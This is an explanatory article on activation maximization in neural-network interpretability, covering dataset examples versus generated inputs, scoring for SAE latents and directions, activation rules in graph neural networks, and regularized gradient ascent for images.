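# Generating realistic inputs that activate a chosen pattern inside a neural network

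## The problem and the basic ideas

Activation maximization is a method for finding out what a part of a neural network responds to. A researcher picks a part, such as a single neuron, and searches for an input (an image, a piece of text, or a graph such as a molecule) that makes it respond as strongly as possible. The resulting input is a clue to what that part detects. Researchers also call the method feature visualization or, when they apply it to language models, dreaming. It belongs to interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

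The neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel did something similar in the 1950s. They showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a certain angle. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, uses that experiment as the model for studying artificial networks. With an artificial network, the experimenter has a large advantage because they can compute which change to the image would raise the response. But a search that aims only for a strong response usually produces visual noise or, for text, gibberish. Most methods therefore add something that keeps the result close to real data, and much of the research is about doing that while still activating the neuron strongly.

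### What a neuron responds to

GoogLeNet is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) looked at unit 143 in one of its middle layers. A simple search for an image that activates the unit produced eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. They then searched for several images at once, with a reward for being different from each other. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, but they all had the texture of fur. The real photographs that activated the unit mostly fitted this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. A description of what a neuron responds to should predict cases like the spoon, which "the top of a dog's head" would not have done.

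A network processes its input in layers, and each layer consists of units, or neurons. For a given input every unit takes some value, its activation. Not every unit has an answer as tidy as fur: unit 55 in a later layer of GoogLeNet responds to cats, to foxes and to cars. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, and spread each feature over many of them. Researchers therefore also study directions. A direction is a list of weights, one for each unit in a layer, and its activation is the weighted sum of the units' activations. (A single neuron is the direction with weight 1 on that neuron and 0 on all others.)

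To find directions with a clear meaning, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few components out of many thousands. Each component is called a latent and ideally stands for one concept. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes latents as a more precise target than neurons. The term "target pattern" covers neurons, directions, latents and sets of units.

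### The search as a formula

Write $x$ for the input and $f(x)$ for the activation of the target pattern when the network processes $x$. The basic problem is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x)$$

Here "arg max" means the $x$ for which $f(x)$ is largest, and $x^*$ denotes that input. The network's weights stay fixed while the input changes. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the problem in this form in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), but required the norm of $x$, the overall size of its pixel values, to stay constant. Some such limit is necessary because they measured a unit's activation by its summed input. In the first layer, this is a linear function of the pixels, so scaling the image up could otherwise raise it forever.

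Their search started from random pixels and followed the gradient, which lists how fast $f$ would rise as each pixel became slightly brighter. Each step changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises $f$, then recomputes the gradient, until $f$ stops rising. Training a network uses the same calculus but changes the weights instead of the inputs.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so text can't be changed gradually. For example, no token is halfway between "dog" and "cat". Methods for text either use the gradient as a rough guide to which tokens to swap or don't use it.

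To keep the result realistic, most methods change what they maximize:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\, f(x) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{realism}(x) \,\right]$$

The function $\mathrm{realism}(x)$ is higher the more $x$ resembles real data. For images it can be as crude as a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. For text it is usually the negative of the cross-entropy, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text's tokens on average, so predictable text scores high. The researcher chooses the weight $\lambda$ (lambda). When it is zero, the formula reduces to the basic problem, and when it is very large, the search returns a highly typical input that has little to do with the target pattern. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, found that the best weight varies greatly between targets, so their method runs many values in parallel.

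Other methods restrict the search to certain $x$, such as images that a generator (a network trained to produce realistic images) can output.

### Real examples from a dataset

The strictest restriction allows only existing inputs. The researcher runs the network on a large collection of images or text, records how strongly each item activates the target pattern, and keeps the items that activate it most. This is the standard approach for language models, so anyone who proposes generating inputs has to explain what is wrong with it.

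Scanning a dataset yields real examples that activate the pattern at a full range of strengths, from weak to strong, whereas a plain search for the maximum gives only an extreme case. One pass over the data also serves thousands of latents at once, while a search has to start afresh for each. *ADAPT*, a search method for text (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025), took about 80 seconds per latent on one graphics processor, so an SAE with 16,000 latents would take about fifteen days. For a handful of latents, search takes less compute, because a scan takes the same compute for one latent as for all of them.

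Real examples also cover more of what a latent does. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), a language model described SAE latents from either passages of web text or passages that another model had generated to activate them. A second model then used each description to pick out further passages that activate the latent. It found 71% of these passages using descriptions based on real text, against 38% using descriptions based on generated text, which were accurate but too narrow. The test passages were also web text, which presumably gave the real examples some advantage.

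A scan's most obvious weakness is that it cannot find text the dataset lacks. Neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open language model, responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Thompson and colleagues found by search that it also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple" and to redundant phrases such as "ie for example" that hardly anyone would write. They compared their prompts with the 64 strongest passages from 500 million tokens of real text. Among prompts about as predictable as ordinary text, the generated ones produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher. The neuron's highest recorded activation was about 10. They acknowledge that dataset examples would also have revealed much of the neuron's behaviour. Enlarging the dataset helps only slowly. De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured how well the best passage lined up with a target direction, on a scale where 1 is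 perfect, and found that each doubling of the dataset added about 0.025.

A real example can also make it hard to tell which part of the picture a unit responds to. If a photograph of a bird on a branch activates the unit, the cause could be the bird or the branch. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) plotted the "Siberian husky" output of an image classifier for a standard set of test photographs. A picture from the "dogsled" class had the highest value, and pictures with snow in the background also scored high. Huskies, sleds and snow occur together, so one cannot tell from the top pictures how much each contributes. Olah and colleagues argue that a search is better at separating such causes, because nothing pushes it to include a branch unless the branch itself raises the activation.

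That argument holds for correlations in the dataset, but the network may have learned the same correlation in training. When Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, generated images of dumbbells from a classifier, the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The researchers guessed that every dumbbell in the training images had an arm holding it. If so, the arm belongs in the generated image because it is part of what the network learned to respond to.

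A coherent list of top examples is weak evidence that a direction has one meaning. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of the language model BERT in several datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date, and in novels, they described people taking documents or business cards out of pockets and briefcases. Across four datasets, the neurons studied showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Annotators also found patterns in 82% of the lists of top sentences for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, compared with 14% of lists of randomly chosen sentences.

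### Why an unrestricted search fails

When datasets are too narrow, one can search all possible inputs instead, but almost none of these are realistic. In text, for example, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives $50{,}000^{12}$, or about $2 \times 10^{56}$, possible prompts of 12 tokens. Thompson and colleagues count such a prompt as within the normal range of text if its cross-entropy under the language model is below 6 per token. Its probability is then at least $e^{-6 \times 12} = e^{-72}$. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most $e^{72}$ prompts, about $2 \times 10^{31}$, meet this criterion, which is fewer than one in $10^{24}$.

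This is a problem because training adjusts the weights using only real data, which puts little constraint on how a unit responds to unrealistic inputs. Some of these inputs will produce high activations more or less by accident, and there are so many of them that the input with the highest activation is very probably unrealistic.

Classifiers can also be confident about images that people would not recognise, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They bred images with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the images that score highest for a class, alters them at random, and repeats. In fewer than 50 generations, this produced images that no person would read as digits but that a handwritten-digit network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. With an ImageNet classifier, images built from regular patterns reached a median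 confidence of 88% across the 1,000 classes. Many of these contained a fragment of the right object, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". If stitching is enough to distinguish baseballs from the other 999 classes, an image can score highly without showing a ball. They also retrained the digit network with the fooling images labelled as such, but could still produce new ones after many rounds.

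The problem was not apparent at first. Erhan and colleagues worked with small networks, on handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel image patches. With only the limit on the norm, they got patterns that looked interpretable, and most of their random starting points led to roughly the same pattern. Bigger images and deeper networks probably gave later searches many more ways to fail.

### Two reasons for wanting realism

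One reason to want realistic examples is that people have to interpret them. A person learns very little about a unit from an image of coloured static that the network classifies as "bell pepper". An odd input can still be useful if the pattern in it is plain, as it is in "ie for example", and realism may not be the best way to make inputs interpretable. When Cardoso and colleagues added a penalty for unpredictable text to a standard search, three raters found the resulting prompts about as hard to interpret as those produced without the penalty.

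The other reason is to learn what the network does on inputs it will meet in use, so an example has to be of a kind that occurs there as well as legible. Graham and colleagues want fluent text partly because it is more likely to appear once a model is in use, and they expect it to reveal more about the underlying mechanism. There is some evidence that gibberish puts a model in an unusual state. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reports that prompts from unrestricted optimization consist of tokens that are rare in ordinary text, and that a simple classifier can distinguish them from natural prompts using only the model's activations, even where the model's outputs are similar. A latent that is active in that state may be active for reasons that never apply to normal text.

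Which reason matters more depends on the task. Someone looking for attacks on a model, or for rare failures, may well prefer a low $\lambda$ and accept strange inputs. A high $\lambda$ has a drawback too, since the realism term then determines part of what appears in the example. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, calls this constraint a "pre-interpretation", meaning that the picture becomes readable because somebody decided beforehand what readable pictures look like.

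### A short history

After the 2009 report by Erhan and colleagues, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the method to large image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). It became widely known in June 2015, when Mordvintsev and colleagues showed that noise could be turned into a recognizable banana by requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. Two weeks later they released code under the name *DeepDream*. Methods using generators followed in 2016, and in 2017 Olah and colleagues arranged the existing methods on a scale from no constraint to real dataset examples. Progress was slower for text. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) and Thompson and colleagues both describe a 2018 attempt that had moderate success on a small model, but another attempt that year failed on BERT. In 2024,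 Thompson and colleagues got readable prompts out of a large language model with Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, which swaps tokens one at a time. By 2026, De Schamphelaere and colleagues had trained a language model to write the activating text directly. For graphs, DISCERN assembles realistic examples by tree search.

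## Scoring how well an input matches the pattern

In the formula for activation maximization, $f(x)$ is a single number, but networks usually compute many numbers for one target pattern. An image classifier applies the same neuron at many positions in the image, and a language model computes a latent's activation separately for each token. The researcher has to combine these values into one score, and different ways of combining them lead the search to different inputs.

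*Feature Visualization* lists the main options for images. A search can maximize the activation of a neuron at a single position, the activations of a channel (the same neuron at all positions), or, as in DeepDream, the squared activations of a whole layer. To show what a classifier associates with a class, a search can maximize either the class's logit, which is its raw score, or its probability. The probability of "dog" also rises when the logits of the other classes fall, so a search can raise it without making the image any more like a dog.

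Thompson and colleagues had a similar difficulty with text. They searched for prompts that would make a language model predict a chosen word next, and scored each prompt by the word's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The search often produced prompts that just repeated the word several times. They then banned prompts containing the word, and the results for "dog" included "canine not running is shown by 1. >The".

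### One latent, many positions

Suppose that a latent has the following activations on three texts of four tokens each.

| Text | Activations | Last position | Largest | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0, 0, 8, 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last position puts B first, the largest activation puts A first, and the mean puts C first.

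Cardoso and colleagues score a prompt by the activation at its last position. In a model that processes text from left to right, an activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so only the last one reflects the whole prompt. But the last position moves whenever the search adds a token at the end. In their example, a latent responds only to the token "foo". A search that can only append tokens has to append "foo" every time to keep its score, and ends up with "foo foo foo" when a better context before a single "foo" might have activated the latent more. Their method therefore also inserts tokens in the middle.

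One token is enough to score well on the largest activation, so the search can use the others to make the text fluent, whereas every token affects the mean. Graham and colleagues tried both scores on about 100 latents of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. They compared Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which also swaps tokens but doesn't optimize for fluency, and considered only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 per token. EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents when they optimized and scored the largest activation, but GCG beat EPO on 68.4% when they used the mean.

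So the choice of score can reverse a comparison between methods. One reason may be that text that repeats a trigger word tends to score well under the mean. Such text is also fairly predictable, so it can meet the cross-entropy limit without being fluent. GCG did produce prompts within the limit for more latents under the mean (98) than under the maximum (80). Graham and colleagues prefer the maximum, partly because Neuronpedia, the public database that supplied their dataset examples, contains the examples with the highest single activations. This makes comparison convenient but doesn't show that the maximum suits every latent.

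It suits "local" latents, which respond sharply to single tokens. A global latent, such as one for French text, can be active over a whole paragraph, so a high value on one word is weak evidence of a match. Cardoso and colleagues estimate locality from a latent's top dataset examples. They divide the largest activation in each example by the sum of all activations in it, then average the results. Text A above would give 1 and text C would give 0.25.

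Scores also need to be normalized, because an activation of 10 may be very high for one latent and ordinary for another, and activations tend to be larger in later layers. Cardoso and colleagues divide a prompt's activation by that of the top dataset example, so a ratio above 1 means that the prompt activates the latent more strongly than any dataset example. They also report where the prompt would rank among the top 15 examples. Ratios work less well for the mean activation. In Graham and colleagues' experiments, EPO's ratios ranged from about −1 to 27 for the largest activation but from −120 to 651 for the mean, probably because some reference values were close to zero.

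Even with a sensible scale, a higher-scoring input isn't always a better example. The neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to "for example" and "i.e." reaches activations of up to 5 on many prompts unrelated to examples. Thompson and colleagues found that it responds mostly to such phrases only above 5, so a search that stopped at 4 could mislead us about what the neuron detects. At the top of the range, however, the search combines several triggers in one prompt, as in "for EX'd example". The researchers think that the neuron responds to several phrases and that the effects of those phrases add up. If so, the highest-scoring prompt combines things the neuron detects and isn't a typical case of any of them.

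*VITAL* (2025) scores images by how closely their activations match a reference distribution, instead of maximizing an activation. It starts from a set of reference images, such as the training images of a class or the images that most activate a neuron, and records how each channel's activations are distributed in several layers. It then searches for an image with a similar distribution. The paper presents this as a remedy for the repetitive patterns that maximization tends to produce. However, the result depends on the reference images, so the score can reintroduce a correlation from the dataset, such as the one between huskies and snow.

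### Directions

For a direction, the usual score is its weighted sum of activations, also called a dot product. Thompson and colleagues applied it to the residual stream of Pythia-12B, the vector of 5,120 numbers to which each layer of the model adds its output. They first standardized each component:

$$f(x) = \left(\frac{h(x) - \mu}{\sigma}\right) \cdot v$$

Here $h(x)$ is the residual stream for prompt $x$, $v$ is the direction, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each component. Without standardization, a few components with large typical values could dominate the sum. They also found that some directions are much easier to activate than others, so they ran 1,024 random prompts for each direction and expressed every result as a number of standard deviations above the average random prompt.

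A dot product can be large because the activations point in the right direction or because they are large overall. Suppose a layer has two units and the direction is (1, 0). Activations of (2, 0) lie along it and give a dot product of 2. Activations of (3, 4) give 3, although most of the activity is in the other unit. The cosine of the angle between the activations and the direction is 1 for the first input, a perfect match, but only 0.6 for the second. To address this, the documentation of a software library from the DEEL project, also titled *Feature Visualization*, describes a setting that raises this cosine to a power, with higher powers giving more importance to the angle. Multiplying the dot product by the cosine squared leaves the first score at 2 and lowers the second to 1.08.

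Scoring an SAE latent also involves choosing a direction, because an SAE uses one set of weights to compute the latent's activation and another, the decoder direction, to reconstruct the layer. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, scored prompts by the dot product with the decoder direction, without the SAE's bias or scaling. For one latent that responds to repeated tokens, a top prompt included the fragment "shenan", which did not repeat. They suspect the search chose it because the latent's direction makes the model more likely to output that fragment, which doesn't mean that the fragment activates the latent.

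### Two latents at once

Sometimes a researcher wants an input that activates two latents together. If the score is the sum of their activations, $a + b$, the search can raise whichever latent is easier and ignore the other, because activations of 12 and 0 score higher than 5 and 5. Using the minimum of the two avoids this, but then raising the stronger latent does not improve the score.

Shabalin and colleagues tried the sum, the minimum and the maximum before settling on the $L_{0.1}$ norm:

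$$L_{0.1}(a, b) = \left(a^{0.1} + b^{0.1}\right)^{10}$$

Raising a number to the power 0.1 flattens it, so the first bit of activation in each latent counts for far more than any later increase. Two latents with activations of 12 and 0 score 12, while two with activations of 5 and 5 score $2^{10} \times 5 = 5{,}120$. In practice, the score adds a constant to each activation and replaces negative results with zero. The constant gives a slightly negative activation a gradient, and the replacement keeps one latent's very negative activation from ruling out an otherwise good prompt.

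They tested this on a latent for legalization and another for Wonder Woman, and wanted both to be active on the same token. The search found a prompt with high activations for both, though below what each could reach alone, and only when they gave fluency very little weight. They also spent a few minutes trying to write such a prompt by hand. "If cannabis was legalized Wonder-weed" activated the Wonder Woman latent on "Wonder-" and the legalization latent on the neighbouring token, "weed". If they had scored each latent by its largest activation anywhere in the text, this readable sentence would have counted as a success.

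Some pairs of latents may have no input that activates both. Cardoso and colleagues, who used the same norm at the last position, point out that two local latents may respond to different tokens, in which case they can't both be active there. They had more success when one latent was local and the other responded to a wide context. For a latent about Marvel films and another for words such as "bit" and "little", the search returned a prompt ending in "Avengers is bits". The search also worked for the Marvel latent and a latent for magnets, both of which respond to wide contexts, and returned a prompt containing "Stark magnet" (Tony Stark is a Marvel character).

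### Activation rules in graph networks

A target pattern can also be a larger set of units. The best-developed example comes from graph neural networks (GNNs), which classify graphs such as molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In each layer, a GNN computes a vector of activations for every node by combining information from the node and its neighbours. A node's vector in layer 2 therefore depends on everything within two steps of the node, a neighbourhood called its ego-graph.

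An activation rule pairs a class with a set of units in one layer that tend to be active together in graphs the GNN assigns to that class. *On GNN explanability with activation rules* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2024) describes INSIDE-GNN, a method for finding such rules. The paper's networks had three layers of 20 units, which allows about a million sets of units per layer ($2^{20}$). The aim is to pick a few that are informative and do not repeat each other.

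INSIDE-GNN first turns the activations of a layer into a matrix of zeros and ones. Each row is a node from one of the graphs, each column is a unit, and an entry is 1 if the unit's activation is above zero. A node activates a rule if all the rule's units are 1 in its row, whatever the values of the other units. A graph supports the rule if at least one of its nodes activates the rule and the GNN assigns the graph to the rule's class.

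Some units are active at almost every node, so finding them active together is no surprise. To account for this, the method builds a background model, which gives the probability $p_{v,k}$ that unit $k$ is active at node $v$. These probabilities must match the number of active units at each node and the number of nodes at which each unit is active. Many sets of probabilities do, so the method uses the one with maximum entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond these totals.

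The information content of a rule with units $A$ measures how surprising its support is under this model:

$$IC(A) = \sum_{\text{supporting graphs}} \; \max_{v} \left( - \sum_{k \in A} \log p_{v,k} \right)$$

The maximum is over the nodes that activate the rule, so each graph contributes only the value of its most surprising node. In a small example, two of four graphs support a rule with two units. The background model gives these units probabilities of 0.72 and 0.34 in one graph and 0.99 and 0.47 in the other. The information content is the sum of the negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities, $0.47 + 1.56 + 0.01 + 1.09 = 3.13$.

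Longer rules tend to have higher information content because they contain more terms, so the method divides the information content by a description length of 1 plus 0.6 for each unit. In the small example, the description length is 2.2 and the score is 1.42. The method then subtracts the same score computed on the graphs that the GNN assigns to the other class, so a rule that is equally surprising in both classes scores about zero. If one class has fewer graphs, its score gets a larger weight. In the example, no graph of the other class activates the rule, so the difference is still 1.42.

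The method keeps the rule with the largest difference and updates the background model by setting the probabilities of the rule's units to 1 at the nodes that activate it. Since $\log 1 = 0$, the rule now has no information content, and similar rules have less than before. The method repeats this search until it has ten rules per layer and class or the best score falls below 10. It avoids scoring all million sets by computing an upper limit on the scores of a set's extensions and skipping them if the limit is too low. A full run took between three minutes and two and a half days per network.

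On a synthetic dataset, we can see what a rule represents. Each graph in this dataset contains either a ring of five nodes or a "house", a square with a triangle on top. One rule with six units was active in 474 graphs that the GNN classified as containing a house and in 16 of the others. The nodes that activated it were mostly the bottom corners of the house, which have two neighbours and are not part of a triangle, but have one neighbour that is.

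To check how much of the network's behaviour the rules capture, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues counted how many nodes activated each rule in each graph, and trained a decision tree to predict the GNN's classification from these counts. The tree agreed with the GNN on 86% to 98% of test graphs across six datasets. Some of these figures are less impressive because one class dominates the dataset. In the dataset on activity against HIV, where the tree reached 96%, about 80% of the graphs belong to one class, so always guessing that class would already do well. The 86% on a protein dataset with a 58–42 class split is better evidence.

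### Matching a graph to a rule

A rule is only a list of units, so it is hard for a person to interpret without a matching graph. Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2022) present DISCERN in *In pursuit of the hidden features of GNN's internal representations*. The method takes rules from an earlier version of INSIDE-GNN and builds a graph for each by tree search. To score how well a graph matches a rule during the search, they write the rule as a vector $a$ with 1 for each of its units and 0 for the rest, and compare it with the embedding $\epsilon$, the GNN's activations for the node at the centre of the graph. They limit each activation to between 0 and 1 so that a few extreme values cannot dominate.

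They propose three scores. The first is the cosine between the two vectors:

$$\text{Cosine}(\epsilon, a) = \frac{\sum_i a_i \epsilon_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \epsilon_i^2}}$$

The second is what they call cross-entropy:

$$\text{CE}(\epsilon, a) = \sum_i a_i \log \epsilon_i$$

The score for rules, also called cross-entropy, is the sum of the log activations of the rule's units. Higher is better, and the maximum is 0, when all the units are fully active. This score is a different measure from the cross-entropy used for fluency, which is better when lower.

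The third, relative cross-entropy, is for finding a graph that matches one rule and no others. It subtracts the cross-entropy of the best-matching rule in a comparison set $R$:

$$\text{Relative-CE}(\epsilon, a, R) = \text{CE}(\epsilon, a) - \max_{r \in R} \text{CE}(\epsilon, r)$$

Suppose a layer has four units and the rule is (1, 1, 0, 0). Graph P has the embedding (0.9, 0.8, 0, 0.1), so the rule's units are strongly active and the others are nearly inactive. Graph Q has the embedding (1, 1, 1, 1), so all four units are fully active. The cosine is $1.7 / (\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{1.46}) \approx 0.995$ for P and $2 / (\sqrt{2} \times 2) \approx 0.707$ for Q. The cross-entropy, using natural logarithms, is $\log 0.9 + \log 0.8 \approx -0.33$ for P and $\log 1 + \log 1 = 0$ for Q. Cosine ranks P first, while cross-entropy ranks Q first.

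The reason is that cross-entropy multiplies the terms for units outside the rule by zero, so it makes no difference whether they are active. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues write that their measures penalize such units, but this isn't true of cross-entropy as they define it. (The standard cross-entropy for yes-or-no values has a second term, $(1 - a_i)\log(1 - \epsilon_i)$, which would penalize them.)

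Relative cross-entropy only partly corrects this. Suppose the comparison set contains one other rule, (0, 1, 0, 1), and we add a graph S with embedding (1, 1, 1, 0.1).

| Graph | Embedding | Cosine | Cross-entropy | Relative cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0.1 | 0.995 | −0.33 | 2.20 |
| Q | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 1, 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.815 | 0 | 2.30 |

Q drops to last place because it also matches the other rule perfectly. S comes first even though its third unit is fully active, because no other rule contains that unit. But if the comparison set included an overlapping rule such as (1, 0, 0, 0), no graph could score above zero, since any graph that activates both units of the target rule also activates the first unit.

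Strong activation and specific activation are different goals, and a score that measures one can barely reflect the other. Cosine ignores the overall size of the embedding, so (0.09, 0.08, 0, 0.01) scores the same 0.995 as P even though every unit is almost inactive. Cosine also drops only slightly when one unit is missing. If nine units of a ten-unit rule are fully active and everything else is off, the cosine is still 0.95, while the cross-entropy is minus infinity, or a very large negative number if the program replaces zero with a tiny number. Cross-entropy is better for finding what is enough to activate a whole rule, and cosine is better for finding what distinguishes the rule from the rest of the layer.

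DISCERN's results show the same division. Graphs found with cosine had embeddings closest to the bare rule vector on five of the six datasets. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also compared the graphs with real ego-graphs that support the rule, counting the node and edge changes needed to turn one into the other. On all three datasets for which they report this distance, the cosine graphs were the furthest from the real ones. On the HIV dataset, the distance was 0.58 of the graph's size for cosine and 0.50 for cross-entropy. This makes sense because a rule doesn't require other units to be off. In the small INSIDE-GNN example, all three nodes that activate the rule also activate other units. Real examples of a rule are often unspecific, so a score that rewards specificity can favor graphs that are less like them. Overall, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues judged cross-entropy slightly better than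 the other two scores, but not significantly.

The choice of score can greatly affect the result for an individual rule. For one rule from a network that predicts whether molecules cause mutations, DISCERN produced part of an amine group, a nitrogen atom with two hydrogens, when it used cross-entropy. With relative cross-entropy it produced ammonia, and with cosine a vinylidene group, which is built around two carbon atoms and contains no nitrogen. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since the tree search is random. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that all three are known to be toxic, so a chemist could not tell from chemical plausibility alone which one best represents the rule.

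## Images by gradient ascent with hand-made realism constraints

An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of about 150,000 numbers, so a search that changed them at random would raise an activation very slowly. Gradient ascent is much faster because a single backward pass through the network gives the effect of each number on the activation. Without constraints, gradient ascent produces noise. For the hand-made constraints in this section, researchers picked a simple property of photographs, such as smoothness, and built it into the search instead of training a model to produce photographs.

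### The loop

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, used gradient ascent to visualize SAE latents of an image classifier, ResNet-18. Without its constraints, the procedure is:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run the network on the image and compute the target's activation, $f(x)$.
3. Work backwards through the layers to get the gradient.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, or until the activation is high enough.

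Steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size. Suppose a unit computes the brightness of a right-hand pixel minus that of its left-hand neighbour. The gradient is then +1 for the right pixel and −1 for the left. If the pixels start at 0.6 and 0.5, the activation is 0.1, and a step of size 0.1 changes them to 0.7 and 0.4, which raises the activation to 0.3. Further steps produce a sharp edge, which is what the unit detects. In a deep network the gradient changes along with the image, so the loop has to recompute it every time. For a latent that responds to golf balls, Flovik's image went from noise to vague circles and then to objects with the texture of a golf ball.

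### Where the noise comes from

Any image is a sum of waves of brightness. Low-frequency waves are broad bands of light and dark, while the highest frequencies alternate from one pixel to the next. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, but unconstrained gradient ascent fills an image with high frequencies.

*Feature Visualization* traces part of the problem to layers that skip positions. If a layer moves a three-pixel-wide filter two pixels at a time, every other pixel falls under two placements of the filter, and the pixels in between fall under only one. The gradient therefore tends to be larger at alternate pixels, whatever the image shows, and each such layer adds its own checkerboard pattern. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, also point to networks' sensitivity to small high-frequency changes. Adversarial examples, which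 are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, exploit the same sensitivity.

The noise is worse for deeper layers. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualized parts of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They got clear pictures from its early layers before adding most of their constraints. They think this is because the gradient passes through fewer layers to reach the input.

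### Penalties and blurring

The most direct remedy is to subtract penalties from the score. Flovik maximizes

$$f(x) - \lambda_{L2}\,\|x\|_2^2 - \lambda_{TV}\,TV(x)$$

The term $\|x\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel values. It discourages extreme values but leaves their arrangement free, because shuffling the pixels doesn't change the sum. The other penalty, total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

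$$TV(x) = \sum_{p} \sqrt{d_{\text{below}}(p)^2 + d_{\text{right}}(p)^2}$$

The sum runs over every pixel $p$ in each colour channel, and $d_{\text{below}}(p)$ and $d_{\text{right}}(p)$ are the differences between its value and those of the pixels below it and to its right. In a single row of pixels, this is just the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours. Some researchers add up the squared differences instead, which has a different effect on edges:

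| Row of pixels | Values | Absolute differences | Squared differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual ramp | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sharp edge | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternating noise | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4 | 4 |

Both versions penalize the noise most. The squared version also penalizes the edge four times as much as the ramp, so it pushes towards soft outlines. (The edge and the noise have the same sum of squared pixel values, 2, so the penalty on pixel size can't distinguish them.)

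Blurring the image a little at every step has a similar effect to a penalty. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues write the update as

$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $r$ is the blur, or any other operation that makes an image more regular. Suppose that the gradient adds 1 to the strength of every wave at each step, and that the blur halves a fine wave but removes only 1% of a broad one. The fine wave settles at a strength of 2 and the broad one at 100. Fine detail can still appear, but only if the gradient pushes for it much harder. This weakens real edges along with the noise, so one researcher replaced the blur in 2016 with a bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges.

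### Random transformations

Instead of penalizing high frequencies, one can shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. The search then maximizes the average activation over these transformations:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[f(\tau(x))\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation. If a pattern alternates from pixel to pixel, a shift of one pixel swaps its light and dark parts. A pattern that raised the activation before the shift will therefore often lower it afterwards, and the gains cancel out. A dog's ear activates an ear detector after a small shift as much as before, so it survives.

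Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced random shifts, or jitter, in 2015. For the images in *Feature Visualization*, each step shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

Transformations, penalties and blurring don't constrain the image's large-scale arrangement, so an image for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered pieces of pepper instead of a whole one. Nguyen and colleagues give two possible reasons. The network may have learned only local features, such as shiny green skin, or it may have learned the whole shape, but adding another patch of skin is easier for the search than assembling a pepper. We can't tell which from the image alone. In 2016, some of the same researchers tried starting from an average of real images, or concentrating changes near the centre. This helped somewhat, but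 the images still looked far from real. The problem persists in recent work by Zhu and Cangelosi, who got images with several ladybirds or butterflies for the small classifier MobileNet.

### Searching in the Fourier domain

The Fourier transform, $\mathcal{F}$, converts an image into a list of its waves, and its inverse, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$, turns the list back into an image. A search can therefore adjust the waves instead of the pixels:

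$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

The search changes $z$, which has one entry for each wave. The fixed weights $w$ are larger for low frequencies, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. *Feature Visualization* chooses the weights so that dividing by them gives all frequencies equal energy in natural images. It treats colours similarly, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together.

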